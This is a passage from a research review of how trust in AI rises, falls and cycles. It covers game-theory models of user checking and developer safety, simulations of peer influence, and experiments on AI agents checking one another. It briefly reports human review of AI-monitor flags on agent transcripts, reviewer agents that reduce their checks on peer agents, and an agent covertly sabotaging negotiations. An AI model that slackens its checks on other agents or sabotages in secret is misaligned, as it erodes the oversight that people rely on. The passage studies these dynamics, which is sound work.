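| 3 | −0.13 | 0.38 | 0.88 |
| 4 | −0.06 | 0.06 | −0.31 |
| 5 | −0.03 | −0.16 | −1.03 |

The first two values are the same in all three columns, so an experiment that measures trust once after a failure and once after a partial recovery cannot show whether a person's trust is settling or about to swing. The next reading could reveal an overshoot, but researchers would need several more to tell whether the swings shrink. Real ratings also contain noise, which might make even the differences between these columns hard to see.

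A second scripted failure, like the one in the construction study, doesn't solve this, because it lowers trust again before the response to the first failure is over. A longer series can also be hard to interpret. Rittenberg and colleagues used 300 trials, but the automation's reliability moved in one direction, so a change in trust could reflect the automation or the participants' response to it.

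Even if the system's reliability stayed constant, researchers would have to measure trust for long enough to see it oscillate. If each full swing lasted about five steps, they would need around ten readings to cover two swings. If errors took a week to surface, those readings would take ten weeks, five times as long as Kahr's delivery-planning experiment.

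## Users who check less and developers who respond: a model that cycles

In the experiments described so far, researchers controlled how reliable the machine was. The developer of a commercial AI system controls its reliability, and may save money by neglecting safety once customers stop checking. In the resulting feedback loop, users respond to the quality of the product and developers respond to how closely users check it.

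A model published in March 2026, from a workshop on AI governance at Teesside University, describes this situation using evolutionary game theory. In game theory, each participant's reward depends on what others choose. The evolutionary version assumes that people copy strategies that work well for others, but not that anyone calculates the best move. For some parameter values, checking and safety rise and fall repeatedly without any outside cause.

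### Trust as checking less

The Teesside model treats trust as a behaviour, checking less often, whereas Lee and See treated it as an attitude. The idea goes back to *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (Han, Perret and Powers, 2020), which argued that people use trust as a shortcut because verifying what a chatbot or virtual assistant has done takes time and effort. In its model, two players meet repeatedly. Each could gain by cheating in any single round, but both do better if both cooperate. A trusting player checks every round until the partner has built up a good enough record, and then checks only occasionally. If a check reveals cheating, the player goes back to responding to every move. This strategy beat constant checking when checking took noticeable time or effort, especially in long relationships with moderate stakes.

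In *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, Perret, Han and colleagues (2025) applied the same strategy to a wider range of games and measured trust by how common such strategies became. This keeps trust separate from cooperation, since a player can cooperate while checking everything. Occasional checking also helped when players made accidental errors, because trusting players missed some errors that would have started retaliation between players who always checked.

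Both models gave the two players the same choices. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) modelled separate populations of users, developers and regulators, but each user made a single decision about whether to adopt an AI system. From some starting points, the model produced a lasting cycle. Regulators enforced the rules when unsafe products appeared, developers complied, regulators then relaxed enforcement to save money, and unsafe products returned. Users trusted the products fully throughout, so only regulation and safety oscillated.

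### Five kinds of user and two kinds of developer

The Teesside model combines repeated checking with separate populations of users and developers. A user and a developer interact for ten rounds, and the developer is either safe in all of them or unsafe in all of them. Users follow one of five strategies, given plain names here instead of the original abbreviations. The last two columns show each strategy's average payoff per round if each check reduces the user's payoff by 0.5.

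| User's strategy | With a safe developer | With an unsafe developer |
|---|---|---|
| Always adopt: uses the AI and never checks | 4.00 | −0.80 |
| Never adopt: does not use the AI or check it | 0 | 0 |
| Constant checker: checks every round, leaves if the AI is unsafe | 3.50 | −0.58 |
| Trusting checker: the same, but checks less after good behaviour | 3.76 | −0.58 |
| Wary checker: the same, but checks less after bad behaviour | 3.50 | −0.32 |

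These figures are based on using a safe AI being worth 4 per round and using an unsafe one being worth −0.2 times as much, or −0.8. Trusting and wary checkers are assumed to check for three rounds and then, on average, in a quarter of the remaining rounds.

With a safe developer, a trusting checker therefore makes 3 + 7 × 0.25 = 4.75 checks. These lower the user's payoff by 2.375 over ten rounds, or about 0.24 per round, which leaves 3.76 per round. With an unsafe developer, a constant checker uses the AI once and loses 0.8, which averages 0.08 per round. The user then stops using the AI but keeps checking it, which takes off another 0.5 per round and brings the average payoff to −0.58.

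A developer also earns 4 for each round in which someone uses its product. Being safe lowers its payoff by 0.5 per round whether or not anyone uses the product, and an unsafe developer loses 0.1 as a penalty in each round when someone does.

| User | Safe developer earns | Unsafe developer earns |
|---|---|---|
| Always adopts | 3.50 | 3.90 |
| Checks, in any of the three ways | 3.50 | 0.39 |
| Never adopts | −0.50 | 0 |

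An unsafe developer earns 3.9 from a checker in the first round and nothing in the other nine. A safe developer therefore earns an average of 3.11 more per round from each checker than an unsafe one does, but 0.4 less from each user who always adopts. If nobody refuses the product, developers earn more by being safe when more than 0.4/3.51, or about 11%, of users check.

### Why checking fades and returns

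The model uses the replicator equation to turn these earnings into changes over time. If x is the share of users who follow a strategy, f is what the strategy earns and f̄ is the average earnings of all users, then

dx/dt = x (f − f̄).

Among users, and likewise among developers, a strategy becomes more common when it earns more than average and rarer when it earns less. Biologists use this rule to model animals that reproduce at different rates, but here it represents people copying others who are doing better.

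Suppose that every developer is safe, and that half the users always adopt while the other half are trusting checkers. Users who always adopt earn 4 and trusting checkers earn 3.76, so the average is 3.88. The ratio of users who always adopt to trusting checkers doubles about every three units of time. The checkers lose ground because checking lowers their payoff and finds nothing, even though they haven't made a mistake or had a bad experience.

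Once fewer than 11% of users check, unsafe developers earn more than safe ones and become more common. Users who never check then suffer more harm, but most developers are safe at first, so users still do better by not checking. Checking becomes worthwhile again only after much harm has occurred. The following thresholds are calculated from the model's payoffs.

| Cost of a check | Some form of checking beats always adopting when safe developers fall below | Never adopting is best when safe developers fall below |
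|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 93% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 49% | 8% |
| 1 | 20% | 16% |

If checking lowers a user's payoff by 0.5, checkers do better than users who always adopt only when more than half of developers are unsafe. Checkers then spread, and once they exceed 11% of users, safe developers gain the advantage. By the time most developers are safe, there are far more checkers than the 11% needed to maintain that advantage. Users who always adopt now do better than checkers, so checking declines and the cycle repeats.

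This is negative feedback with a lag, as in the worked example at the start. In this model, the lag comes from the time a strategy takes to spread through a population, not from anyone receiving late information.

Unsafe developers profit only from users who never check, not from the trusting checkers, whose behaviour defines trust in the model. Developers never change their type, so a user who checks one in the first round can't be cheated by it later. The 2020 model by Han and colleagues included a player who cooperates until the partner trusts it and then cheats, but the Teesside model has no such developer. It therefore describes users who check being replaced by users who don't, rather than a user who grows careless after a run of good results. Adding a developer that waits for trust before cutting corners would better test whether growing trust itself causes a cycle.

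### Three outcomes

The model's authors ran the equations from equal shares of all strategies and found three outcomes.

When the cost of checking was low, wary checkers became the most common users and all developers became safe. At a cost of 0.5, most users adopted without checking for much of the time, but checkers periodically displaced them, and the share of safe developers oscillated between high and low values. At a cost of 1, users who always adopted dominated at first, developers became unsafe, and users then abandoned the product.

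Low checking costs may not sustain cooperation permanently. If checking costs nothing, checkers get the same payoff as users who always adopt, so enough of them can remain to keep developers safe. But if checking has any cost, checkers slowly become rarer relative to users who always adopt once developers are safe. At a cost of 0.1, the ratio of users who always adopt to trusting checkers doubles only about every 15 units of time, so a chart could appear to show permanent cooperation simply because it ends before the next wave of unsafe products. This fits the paper's stability analysis, in which a population of safe developers is stable only if the penalty for being unsafe exceeds the cost of safety.

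The table of thresholds helps explain why expensive checking is fragile. When a check costs 1, checking is the best choice only while the share of safe developers is between about 16% and 20%. Above that range, users do better by always adopting, and below it they do better by leaving.

But the reported collapse also depends on how the model treats strategies that have almost died out. While developers are safe, users who never adopt earn 4 less per round than those who always do, so they nearly disappear. By a rough calculation from the payoffs, fewer than one user in a billion billion would still refuse the product when half of developers had turned unsafe. The equations can bring a strategy back from so small a share. In a real population, nobody would be left to copy, so the strategy would return only if someone decided independently to quit. Small differences in how a computer handles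 such tiny numbers could also affect whether a simulation ends in collapse or goes through another slow cycle.

### Whether the oscillations last

At a cost of 0.5, the oscillations can continue indefinitely in the equations. The shares of users and developers following each strategy cycle around a point where 89% of users always adopt, 11% are wary checkers and 49% of developers are safe. At this point, no strategy in use has an advantage over another. If the shares start slightly away from it, they circle it without getting closer or moving away. Small cycles take about 21 units of time. Larger cycles take longer, and the starting shares determine their size.

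This explanation differs from the published one, which links the cycles to a mixture of users who always adopt and users who never do. With the paper's values, that mixture can't exist because it would require 500% of users to always adopt (the safety cost of 0.5 divided by the penalty of 0.1). The paper also lists the mixture with wary checkers but excludes it as impossible. That is correct when unsafe AI still benefits users, but not when it harms them, as it does in the paper's simulations.

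The same structure appears in the inspection game, a standard model where citizens decide whether to commit a crime and inspectors decide whether to pay for an inspection. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) shows that the game's replicator equations keep one quantity constant, much as a frictionless pendulum keeps its energy. The rates of crime and inspection therefore follow closed loops whose size depends on their starting values.

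A cycle of this kind is easy to disturb. When Ishikawa and Fontanari simulated 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors copying one another, chance always ended the cycle, because eventually everyone in each group used the same strategy, leaving no alternative to copy.

The same conflict of interest can settle or cycle, depending on how quickly and accurately one side responds to the other. In a version of the game from *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013), citizens still copy successful strategies, but the inspector always makes the best response to the visible crime rate. That version has a stable equilibrium with some crime and some inspection.

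### What penalties change

While the cycle lasts, a larger penalty for unsafe AI doesn't make more developers safe. Ishikawa and Fontanari prove the equivalent result for their game, where the average crime rate over a cycle depends on what inspections cost and what inspectors gain by catching someone, but not on the size of the penalty.

In the Teesside model, with checks costing 0.5, raising the penalty from 0.1 to 0.3 would likewise leave the average share of safe developers over a cycle at 49%. The average share of checkers would fall from 11% to 6%, because fewer checks would be enough to make unsafe development unprofitable. Lowering the cost of checks to 0.1 raises the average share of safe developers to about 93%.

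When the penalty exceeds 0.5, the cost of being safe, developers prefer safety even if nobody checks. The cycle then stops, and a population of safe developers and users who always adopt becomes stable. A market with unsafe products and no adoption is also stable, because a developer with no users faces no penalty but would still bear the cost of safety. Since the model is bistable in this case, a strong penalty can fail if users have already left, and a regulator that acts late may have to win users back as well as punish developers.

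### Chance and individual learning

The paper also models populations of 100 users and 100 developers in which people copy others imperfectly and occasionally try something new. These calculations give the share of time that the populations spend in each state, so they cannot show a cycle directly. When checking lowers a user's payoff only slightly, it again supports safe development. When it lowers the payoff by 0.5 or 1, the trusting and wary checkers lose their advantage, and most users either always adopt or never do, depending on the penalty.

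In a third version, 100 simulated users and 100 simulated developers learned from their own results using Q-learning. Each kept a running estimate of what each strategy earned and moved it 5% of the way towards the latest result. They usually picked the strategy with the highest estimate, but 5% of the time they picked at random.

In this version, a high cost of checking also leads to unsafe products and no adoption, but the cost has to be much higher. At a cost of 1, where adoption collapsed in the replicator equations, enough trusting checkers remained to keep developers making safe products. These checkers became less common at 1.5, and adoption collapsed at 2. The paper reports no oscillations, but its curves average ten simulations, which would hide cycles that were out of step with one another.

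Random choices may account for part of the difference, because they stop any strategy from dying out and so guarantee some checking. But with five strategies, they guarantee only about 3% checkers in total, well below the 11% that developers respond to, so how the simulated users learn must matter too. The cycle depends on people copying one another in the way the replicator equation assumes, and the paper does not test that assumption on real people.

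### From the equations to people

The closest human evidence comes from games unrelated to AI. Xu, Wang and Wang (2012), in *Periodic frequencies of the cycles in 2×2 games*, reanalysed an experiment in which 864 people played one of 12 abstract games for 200 rounds. Players were in groups of eight, split into two populations of four, and each round they met a random opponent from the other population. As in the Teesside model, one side's best choice changed with what the other side did.

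The groups' choices circled in the predicted direction, about as often in the second hundred rounds as in the first. The effect was clear in 11 of the 12 games. But the cycles were small and slow, with a full turn taking between 17 and 150 rounds on average. The standard replicator equation was a poor guide to their speed. In one game, it predicted 0.42 turns per round, while people completed 0.05.

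The unit of time in the Teesside model does not correspond to any calendar period. Doubling every payoff would make the cycle twice as fast without changing which strategy is best at any point. The payoffs are illustrative and not fitted to data, so a cycle of 21 units could represent weeks or decades.

Other parameter values would also make the cycle milder. If unsafe AI did ten times as much harm, trusting checkers would do better than users who never check as soon as about 3% of developers were unsafe, even if each check reduced a user's payoff by 0.5. People may therefore be much quicker to resume checking a system that can delete their files than one that drafts their emails.

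In the model, each user follows one strategy through all ten rounds, and the share of users following each strategy rises and falls. The population could therefore cycle even if no individual's trust did. One person might start checking after an incident and never stop, while newcomers who don't remember it adopt without checking. Workers may also copy colleagues' checking habits without knowing whether those habits help, a possibility the replicator equation leaves out.

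The AI's quality also changes in this model, whereas it must stay constant in a self-sustained cycle of trust. Users start checking because products have become less safe, so from their side the swing is forced. But developers cut corners because users had stopped checking, and no outside event drives both groups. The cycle is therefore self-sustained only if developers count as part of the system.

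Researchers could not distinguish this cycle from a series of unrelated bad releases by surveying users. They would need records of both checking and safety over several turns, from a period when penalties and the effort required to check stayed about the same. If the model is right, checking should decline while products are still safe, and safety should get worse only afterwards. Checking should then recover before safety does. If safety usually got worse first, while users were still checking as much as ever, something other than reduced checking would have started the decline.

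## Trust that spreads among colleagues and between AI agents

In the Teesside model, people switch to whichever strategy earns more. But a programmer who sees the rest of the team accept AI-written code unread may start doing the same just because it seems normal. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* simulates this effect among 400 workers whose AI never gets better or worse. AI agents now work in teams too, and have to decide how closely to check their teammates.

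### A simulated workforce

At each of 100 steps, every simulated worker gets a task and either solves it alone, accepts the AI's answer unchecked, or checks the answer first. Workers differ in ability and in skill at checking. Each keeps a running estimate of how often the AI is right, partly right or wrong. Workers who check an answer find out which of the three it was. If they accept it unchecked, they learn less and form too favourable an impression of the AI.

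Workers usually pick the option that looks best, but not always. The chance of picking an option is proportional to exp(θU), where U is its expected payoff. A right answer is worth 1, a partly right one 0.5 and a wrong one 0, minus the effort involved. The higher θ is, the more consistently workers pick the option that looks best. At θ = 10, the value in most of the simulations, they are about 2.7 times as likely to pick an option that looks better by 0.1 as the alternative.

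Overreliance here is the average error that workers accept unchecked, counting 1 for a wrong answer and 0.5 for a partly right one. A worker who correctly decides that checking isn't worth the effort still scores 0.15 if the AI is right 80% of the time, partly right 10% and wrong 10%. The paper therefore also reports regret, the payoff a worker loses by not making the best available choice.

In the experiments on peer influence, workers had hard tasks and a poor AI. When they learned from their colleagues' experiences with the AI, their trust levels moved closer together, but average overreliance stayed between 0.30 and 0.31. The results were the same whether workers were connected at random or through a few very well-connected people.

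Averaging explains why. If three colleagues with trust of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 keep averaging their views, all three end up at 0.6, their starting mean. The mean stays the same as long as everyone's view carries equal weight, but it can move if people pass on opinions instead of experiences and the best-connected people hold unusual opinions. In simulations where the best-connected people started out wary, average trust ended at 0.455 instead of 0.530, and overreliance fell from 0.299 to 0.272.

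Seeing what colleagues do had a much larger effect than hearing what happened to them. This version adds a bonus for accepting unchecked output, equal to s times the share of a worker's contacts who did so at the previous step. Overreliance rose from 0.303 to 0.513, and the share of tasks on which workers checked the AI fell from 0.292 to 0.004. This was positive feedback, because each worker who stopped checking made stopping more attractive to others.

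The paper then tried three remedies in a group with s = 0.3.

| Remedy | Share of tasks checked | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 0.22 |
| Make colleagues' checks visible too | 100% | 0.07 |
| Reduce the influence of unchecked use by 40% | 17% | 0.20 |
| Make checking 75% cheaper | 12% | 0.24 |

Making checks visible eliminated overreliance, and reducing peer influence lowered it from 0.49 to 0.39. The paper concludes that changing what people see others do works better than making checks easier.

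The comparison is uneven, though. Visible checks had a weight of 1.0, more than three times that of visible unchecked use. At that weight, seeing every colleague check was worth as much to a worker as correcting a wrong answer. With smaller weights, the recovery was only partial. The other two remedies are easier to compare. On an average hard task, making checks easier raises the payoff of checking by about 0.11, and damping lowers the payoff of unchecked use by up to 0.12. These changes are about the same size, and their effects on checking were similar. In the Teesside model, which has no peer pressure, easier checks helped a great deal.

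### When a group tips

A simplified version of the model shows when peer influence could produce a sudden collapse in checking. People have two choices, accepting output unchecked or being careful. Let u be the share who accept it unchecked, and let c be the advantage of being careful when nobody can see what others do. If everyone sees the group's average behaviour, a steady share has to satisfy

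u = σ(θ(su − c)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts a difference in payoff into a share between 0 and 1. Solving for c gives

c = su − (1/θ) ln[u/(1 − u)].

This is the value of c at which a share u would sustain itself. If c always falls as u rises, each value of c corresponds to a single share, and the group has one resting state. Two stable states are possible only if c rises with u somewhere. The slope of c with respect to u is s − 1/[θu(1 − u)], which is positive only where u(1 − u) is greater than 1/(θs). Since u(1 − u) is never more than 1/4, θs must exceed 4 for two stable states to be possible.

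With θ = 10 and s = 0.6, θs is 6, so the slope is zero at u = ½(1 ± √(1 − 4/6)), or about 0.21 and 0.79. Putting these shares into the equation gives c ≈ 0.26 and c ≈ 0.34. The group has two stable states only if c lies between those values.

| Advantage of being careful (c) | Stable share accepting unchecked, careful group | Stable share accepting unchecked, careless group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | none | 96% |
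| 0.27 | 12% | 95% |
| 0.30 | 7% | 93% |
| 0.33 | 5% | 88% |
| 0.35 | 4% | none |

Suppose c starts at 0.35 and slowly falls, perhaps because deadlines get tighter. Unchecked use rises gradually from 4% to 21%, then jumps to 96% when c drops below 0.26. The group shows hysteresis, because easing the deadlines until c is back at 0.30 would not restore checking, and c would have to exceed 0.34.

The full simulation showed no hysteresis. Groups that started with high trust and groups that started with low trust reached the same end state at every value of s up to 0.6, even with θ = 30. Checking declined smoothly as s increased. The paper attributes this to differences between workers, chance, and changes in c as workers learn.

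The published figures suggest another reason for the missing hysteresis. The simplified model has two stable states only if c is positive, which means that most people would be careful if they could not see one another. Overreliance was about 0.52 when nearly all the simulated workers accepted output unchecked, and 0.303 without peer pressure, which suggests that roughly 58% accepted output unchecked even without that pressure. That corresponds to a c of about −0.03. On this rough estimate, the group had no stable careful state to leave, so the missing hysteresis is weak evidence about teams in which checking is the norm.

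Even a group with two stable states would tip once and stay there. It would cycle only if some slow process pushed c above 0.34 while people were careless and below 0.26 while they were careful. Accumulating damage might do this. In an invented example, visible errors raise c by 0.01 a week while most people accept output unchecked, and c falls by 0.005 a week once most people check and incidents become rare. c would take about 8 weeks to rise across the range and 17 to fall back, so the group would go from carelessness to caution and back about every 25 weeks with the same AI throughout. If the damage raised c only to 0.32, the group would stay careless.

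The simulation has no slow process of this kind. The quality of its AI is fixed, and workers who stop checking come to overrate it, which lowers c further and leads to lock-in. The developers in the Teesside model are a better candidate for the slow process, since their products become more harmful after checking fades.

### Whether people copy their colleagues

Field data show AI use spreading through workplaces. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers in the first four months of 2026. Among engineers who had not yet tried the company's Copilot command-line agent, the odds of trying it in a given week were 216% higher if more than a quarter of the people under the same second-level manager had recently used it than if none had. The odds were 82% higher if the engineer's own manager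 had used it.

The analysis compared engineers within the same week and division, but colleagues also share projects and instructions, so not all of this is imitation. More importantly, trying an agent is different from accepting its work unread, so the strength of peer influence on checking, the model's s, is still unknown.

Norms of using AI may also soften people's reactions when it fails. In Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025), *Would I regret being different?*, participants imagined being a new consultant who asks either an AI tool or a senior analyst for help with a report that the client then dislikes. They reported more regret after choosing the AI, but the difference was smaller if colleagues or the boss usually used AI. If people who feel less regret also change their habits less, a norm of using AI would weaken the effect of failures on reliance. However, the scenario was hypothetical,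 and the experiment did not measure what participants would do next.

Making people's use of AI visible to others can also reduce how much they rely on it. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2025), 450 freelancers categorised images with AI recommendations, and an evaluator's ratings affected who would be offered more work. When the evaluator could see how often workers switched to the AI's answer, they switched in 26.2% of cases instead of 30.5%, and their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. The workers had not become more selective about when to follow the AI, so the reliance they gave up was mostly useful.

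The simulated workers watch their colleagues but don't worry about being watched. A real display of who checks and who doesn't would make people do both, and might lead some to refuse good advice to look independent. But Almog's workers were observed by someone who influenced their pay, and people may care less about what their peers see.

### Teams that do not converge

Sharing experience made the simulated workers more alike, but trust within real teams doesn't always converge. In *Modeling Automation Trust Diffusion in Teams*, Renata and Lee simulated teams whose members talk to each other, take turns with an automated system and learn from their own experience of it. The members' trust did not converge over time, which was consistent with data from human teams. Renata and Lee call this contingent behaviour, meaning that small disturbances can lead similar teams or people to different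 end points. They point out that studies that assume convergence typically last only hours or days, whereas a crew on a deep-space mission would work with the same automation for much longer.

An experiment shows that colleagues' reports affect trust, at least in the short term. In *TIP*, Guo, Yang and Shi (2023) had 15 pairs of people search for threats with two drones, one right 90% of the time and the other 60%. After each of 15 sessions, participants rated the drone they had used and told their teammate the rating.

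The researchers extended the Beta model from the Michigan threat-detection studies to include this second-hand experience. Hearing that a teammate trusts a drone more than you do adds to your count of good experiences, in proportion to the gap between your ratings and to your trust in the teammate. Suppose your counts of good and bad experiences are both 5, so your trust in the drone is 0.50. Your teammate reports a trust of 0.80, your trust in the teammate is 0.9, and second-hand experience has a weight of 2. The good count rises by 2 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.54, and your trust in the drone becomes 5.54/10.54, or about 0.53.

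Including teammates' reports in the model reduced its typical error from 0.085 to 0.057 for the better drone and from 0.107 to 0.082 for the worse one. Some improvement was to be expected, because the model with reports has two extra parameters per drone and Guo and colleagues tested both models on the same ratings used to fit them. They also proved that the trust their model predicts eventually settles, but a few participants' trust oscillated, and the model could not follow it.

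These results are compatible with Renata and Lee's. Each person's trust can settle at a different level, and in the pairs model a report from a distrusted teammate has little effect. Two colleagues who stop believing each other could therefore continue to differ in how much they trust the AI system, even if they keep talking. This divergence is closer to bistability than to a cycle, and a team's average can hide it, since one member's growing trust may cancel out another's growing distrust.

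Renata and Lee suggest keeping teams calibrated through structured debriefs or shared displays of the automation's performance. The simulation of 400 workers suggests that teams should be careful about what a debrief reveals. Sharing the results of checks gives everyone better evidence, but people who mainly learn that nobody else is checking may check less themselves.

### Checking between AI agents

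AI agents in a team also have to choose how much of a teammate's work to check. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) measured this choice with a survival game and, like the Teesside model, treated reduced checking as trust.

Four agents each know the answer to one arithmetic puzzle, and the team needs all four answers for a password. Each agent can see who has endorsed an answer to the other puzzles, but not the answer itself. In each round, an agent can pass, pay one of its four coins to solve another agent's puzzle for itself, or submit a password. A correct password frees every surviving agent, and a wrong one eliminates the agent that submitted it. If no agent submits a password, the game eliminates an agent at random. An agent that escapes scores the coins it has left.

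Three of the agents ran on the model under test, and the fourth followed a script that set when its answer would be wrong. The other three were never told about these errors, so they had to infer them from conflicting endorsements or a failed password. They carried a written summary of earlier games into each new one. Chen compared their behaviour with that of the same model without this memory, to separate trust from the model's general tendency to check.

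| Model | Checks per game, no memory | With a reliable partner | Reduction | Partner failed in first game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 73% | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 58% | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 85% | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 76% | 2.76 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 41% | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 8% | 5.17 |

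The four more capable models cut their checking by roughly 60% to 85%. This includes checks on every teammate, and with a reliable partner, at most about a quarter of the checks were on the scripted agent. Most of the reduction therefore came from checking the other agents less, which were copies of the same model.

After a failure in the first game, most models reduced their checking only gradually over the next ten reliable games, and it did not fall to the level they reached with a partner that never failed. Sonnet was an exception, averaging 2.19 checks with the early failure and 2.20 without it. When the partner was right for three games and then wrong for two, Opus averaged 2.51 checks per game and Sonnet 2.87, both well below the averages for the same models without memory.

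The agents aimed a larger share of their checks at the scripted partner after two failures in a row than after two failures several games apart, though the total number of checks hardly differed. Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at that partner after consecutive failures and 24% after separated ones. For Opus, the figures were 53% and 37%. Chen suggests that the agents' memory works like a compressed story, in which a partner seems unreliable after two adjacent failures but not after two scattered ones.

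Models that checked less often did better, with GPT-5.1 scoring highest in every condition. Gemini 2.5 Flash agents survived only 44% of the time, and 99% of their deaths came in rounds when no agent submitted a password. But the game is designed to penalize hesitation, and frequent checking could be worthwhile if wrong answers carried a heavier penalty.

The agents' trust, measured by reduced checking, rose with success and fell with failure, as human trust does. The script fixed the failures in advance, so these swings were forced. A cycle was also unlikely to appear in eleven games with at most three failures.

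### Reacting to evidence and choosing well

Whether checking less often is an improvement depends on what the checks cost and what they could prevent. For *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) therefore built 324 scenarios in which they could calculate the best choice exactly. In each one, a model decides three times in a row whether to rely on a partner, test it, help it or take over. The instructions give the costs and the rules for how the partner performs.

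On average, the seven models chose the best action between 81% and 99% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol got all three decisions right in 97% of scenarios, while the weakest model did so in 57%.

Some of the others responded to evidence but chose badly. Across 36 pairs of histories that differed in what the partner had done or how it worked, Claude Sonnet 5 always changed or kept its choice when it should have, but both choices were the best available in only 86% of the pairs. In one case, it should have kept a basic contract after a success and moved to a performance-based one after a failure. It instead chose the performance-based contract after the success and a more expensive guaranteed one after the failure. Such a model would seem to respond sensibly by Chen's measure, because it becomes more cautious after failures.

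Many of the models also bought tests they didn't need. In 32 scenarios, the best first move was not to test, but Sonnet tested in 29 of them and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. In one of these scenarios, every model except Sol bought a test that cost 0.30 and reduced expected later losses by only 0.046. Yet Sonnet missed chances to learn from ordinary work. In 15 scenarios, it was worth dividing the work in a slightly more expensive way that showed how well a partner performed. Sonnet chose the immediately cheaper option in 14 of them, although it readily paid for tests labelled as audits.

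These scenarios state probabilities that nobody would know about a real partner, so how much an agent checks may depend heavily on what its instructions claim. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested AI reviewers on drafts with a 30% error rate. Reviewers who were told the rate was 3% made an average of 7.2 fewer lookups per draft than those told the true rate.

Accurate trust doesn't guarantee a good outcome either. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026), AI agents negotiated repeatedly while one of them secretly tried to prevent agreement. The others could identify the saboteur within a few games, but this did not reliably lead to better agreements.

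### People and agents in one workflow

In many companies, AI agents already stand between the people in charge and the work. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Anthropic's AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and people review about 50 of them. What people learn about an agent therefore depends on how closely other agents check it. The experiments on AI agents did not include people, so any effect on human trust is an inference.

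Suppose a coding agent makes an error in 10% of its tasks. A reviewing agent checks 80% of the tasks and catches every error in them, so 2% of tasks reach a person with an error. After a long run of good results, the reviewer cuts its checking by three-quarters, which is within the range that Chen found. It now checks 20% of tasks, so 8% reach the person with an error. The person sees four times as many errors, although neither agent's capability has changed.

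If the person complains and the complaint enters the reviewer's memory, the reviewer checks more, errors become rare, and the reviewer can then check less again. This is negative feedback with two possible delays, one before the person notices the errors and one before the reviewer hears about them. In the earlier worked example, a second step of delay made the loop less stable. Whether a real workflow would oscillate depends on how strongly the reviewer and the person react. Chen's results cover only the reviewer's side, in a simple game.

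Agreement between AI agents can also mislead the person they advise. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave 348 people advice from one or more AI advisers, each right 70% of the time on yes-or-no predictions. High agreement among the advisers encouraged people to rely on them too much, and a single dissenting adviser reduced the pressure to conform.

Agreement among advisers is stronger evidence when they reach their answers independently. If three independent advisers are each right 70% of the time, a unanimous answer is right about 93% of the time. If the second and third accept whatever the first one says, all three always agree but are right only 70% of the time. Agents that learn to stop checking each other would move a team from the first case towards the second. People would then see the agents agree more often and might trust the team more, even though the agreement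 had become less informative.

A group of identical agents might also tip more abruptly than a group of people. In the simulation of 400 workers, differences between individuals weaken the combined effect of peer influence. With θs = 6, the group no longer has two stable states once those differences reduce that effect by more than a third. Copies of one model that share a memory differ less, so a single incident could change all of their checking at once.

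## Systems that estimate a user's trust and respond to it

If an AI system could tell when a user trusts it too much or too little, it could show a warning or explain an answer at that moment. Nobody can observe trust directly, so engineers treat it as a hidden state that the system estimates from what the user does. The system then compares the estimate with a target and changes its own behaviour to close the gap.

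People adjust their trust in a system based on what they see of it. A system that estimates this trust and changes what it shows them in response adds a second feedback loop around the first. Depending on how well its controller is tuned, the system could damp swings in trust or cause them.

### Choosing how much information to show

In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020) tested an early version of such a system in an online game. Participants searched buildings that might contain gunmen. A robot scouted each building first and recommended light or heavy armour. A search took 3 seconds in light armour and 7 in heavy armour, but participants in light armour who met gunmen lost another 20 seconds to injury. Half the buildings contained gunmen, and the robot was right 70% of the time.

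The researchers varied what they call transparency, the amount of information that came with each recommendation. At the low level, participants saw only whether the robot had detected gunmen and which armour it recommended. The medium level added a bar showing how much danger the robot's sensors had picked up. The high level also included seven thermal images from inside the building, which participants could judge for themselves.

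The controller uses a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard method for choosing actions when the true state of things is hidden.

| Part of the model | In the armour task |
|---|---|
| Hidden states | trust (low or high) and workload (low or high) |
| Observations | whether the person follows the recommendation, and how long they take to decide |
| Inputs the controller cannot choose | the current recommendation, and whether the last one was right |
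| Input the controller can choose | transparency (low, medium or high) |

After each response, the controller updates the probabilities that trust is high and that workload is high. It then picks the level of transparency with the best expected result, weighing good armour choices against quick decisions.

Akash and colleagues fitted the model to 196 people, who each completed three missions of 15 buildings, one at each level of transparency. In most situations, high transparency was the level most likely to turn high trust into low trust. The researchers think this is because the extra information helped people avoid following faulty advice. People in the high-trust state followed the recommendation 98% of the time, and people in the low-trust state rejected it more than 99% of the time. These rates are so close to 100% that the hidden state is little more than a record of whether the person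 followed the recommendation. The model may therefore predict compliance well without revealing much about trust as an attitude.

The right amount of compliance also isn't obvious. If the chance of gunmen is p, wearing light armour loses 3 + 20p seconds on average, which is less than the 7 seconds for heavy armour only when p is below 20%. After the robot reports that a building is safe, the chance of gunmen is still 30%. Without further evidence, participants should have worn heavy armour everywhere, although the robot was right more often than not. A good target for trust therefore depends on how serious mistakes are as well as on how often the system is right. The controller allows for this because its measure of success counts the seconds lost.

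Two further experiments, with 197 people in the analysis, compared the controller with fixed levels of transparency. Fixed high transparency led to the best armour choices and the slowest decisions. The controller fell between fixed low and fixed high transparency on both measures. When the researchers gave armour choices 91% of the weight, people chose better than with fixed medium transparency, but took longer. The controller thus let designers choose a compromise between better choices and faster decisions, but it did not beat every fixed level on both measures.

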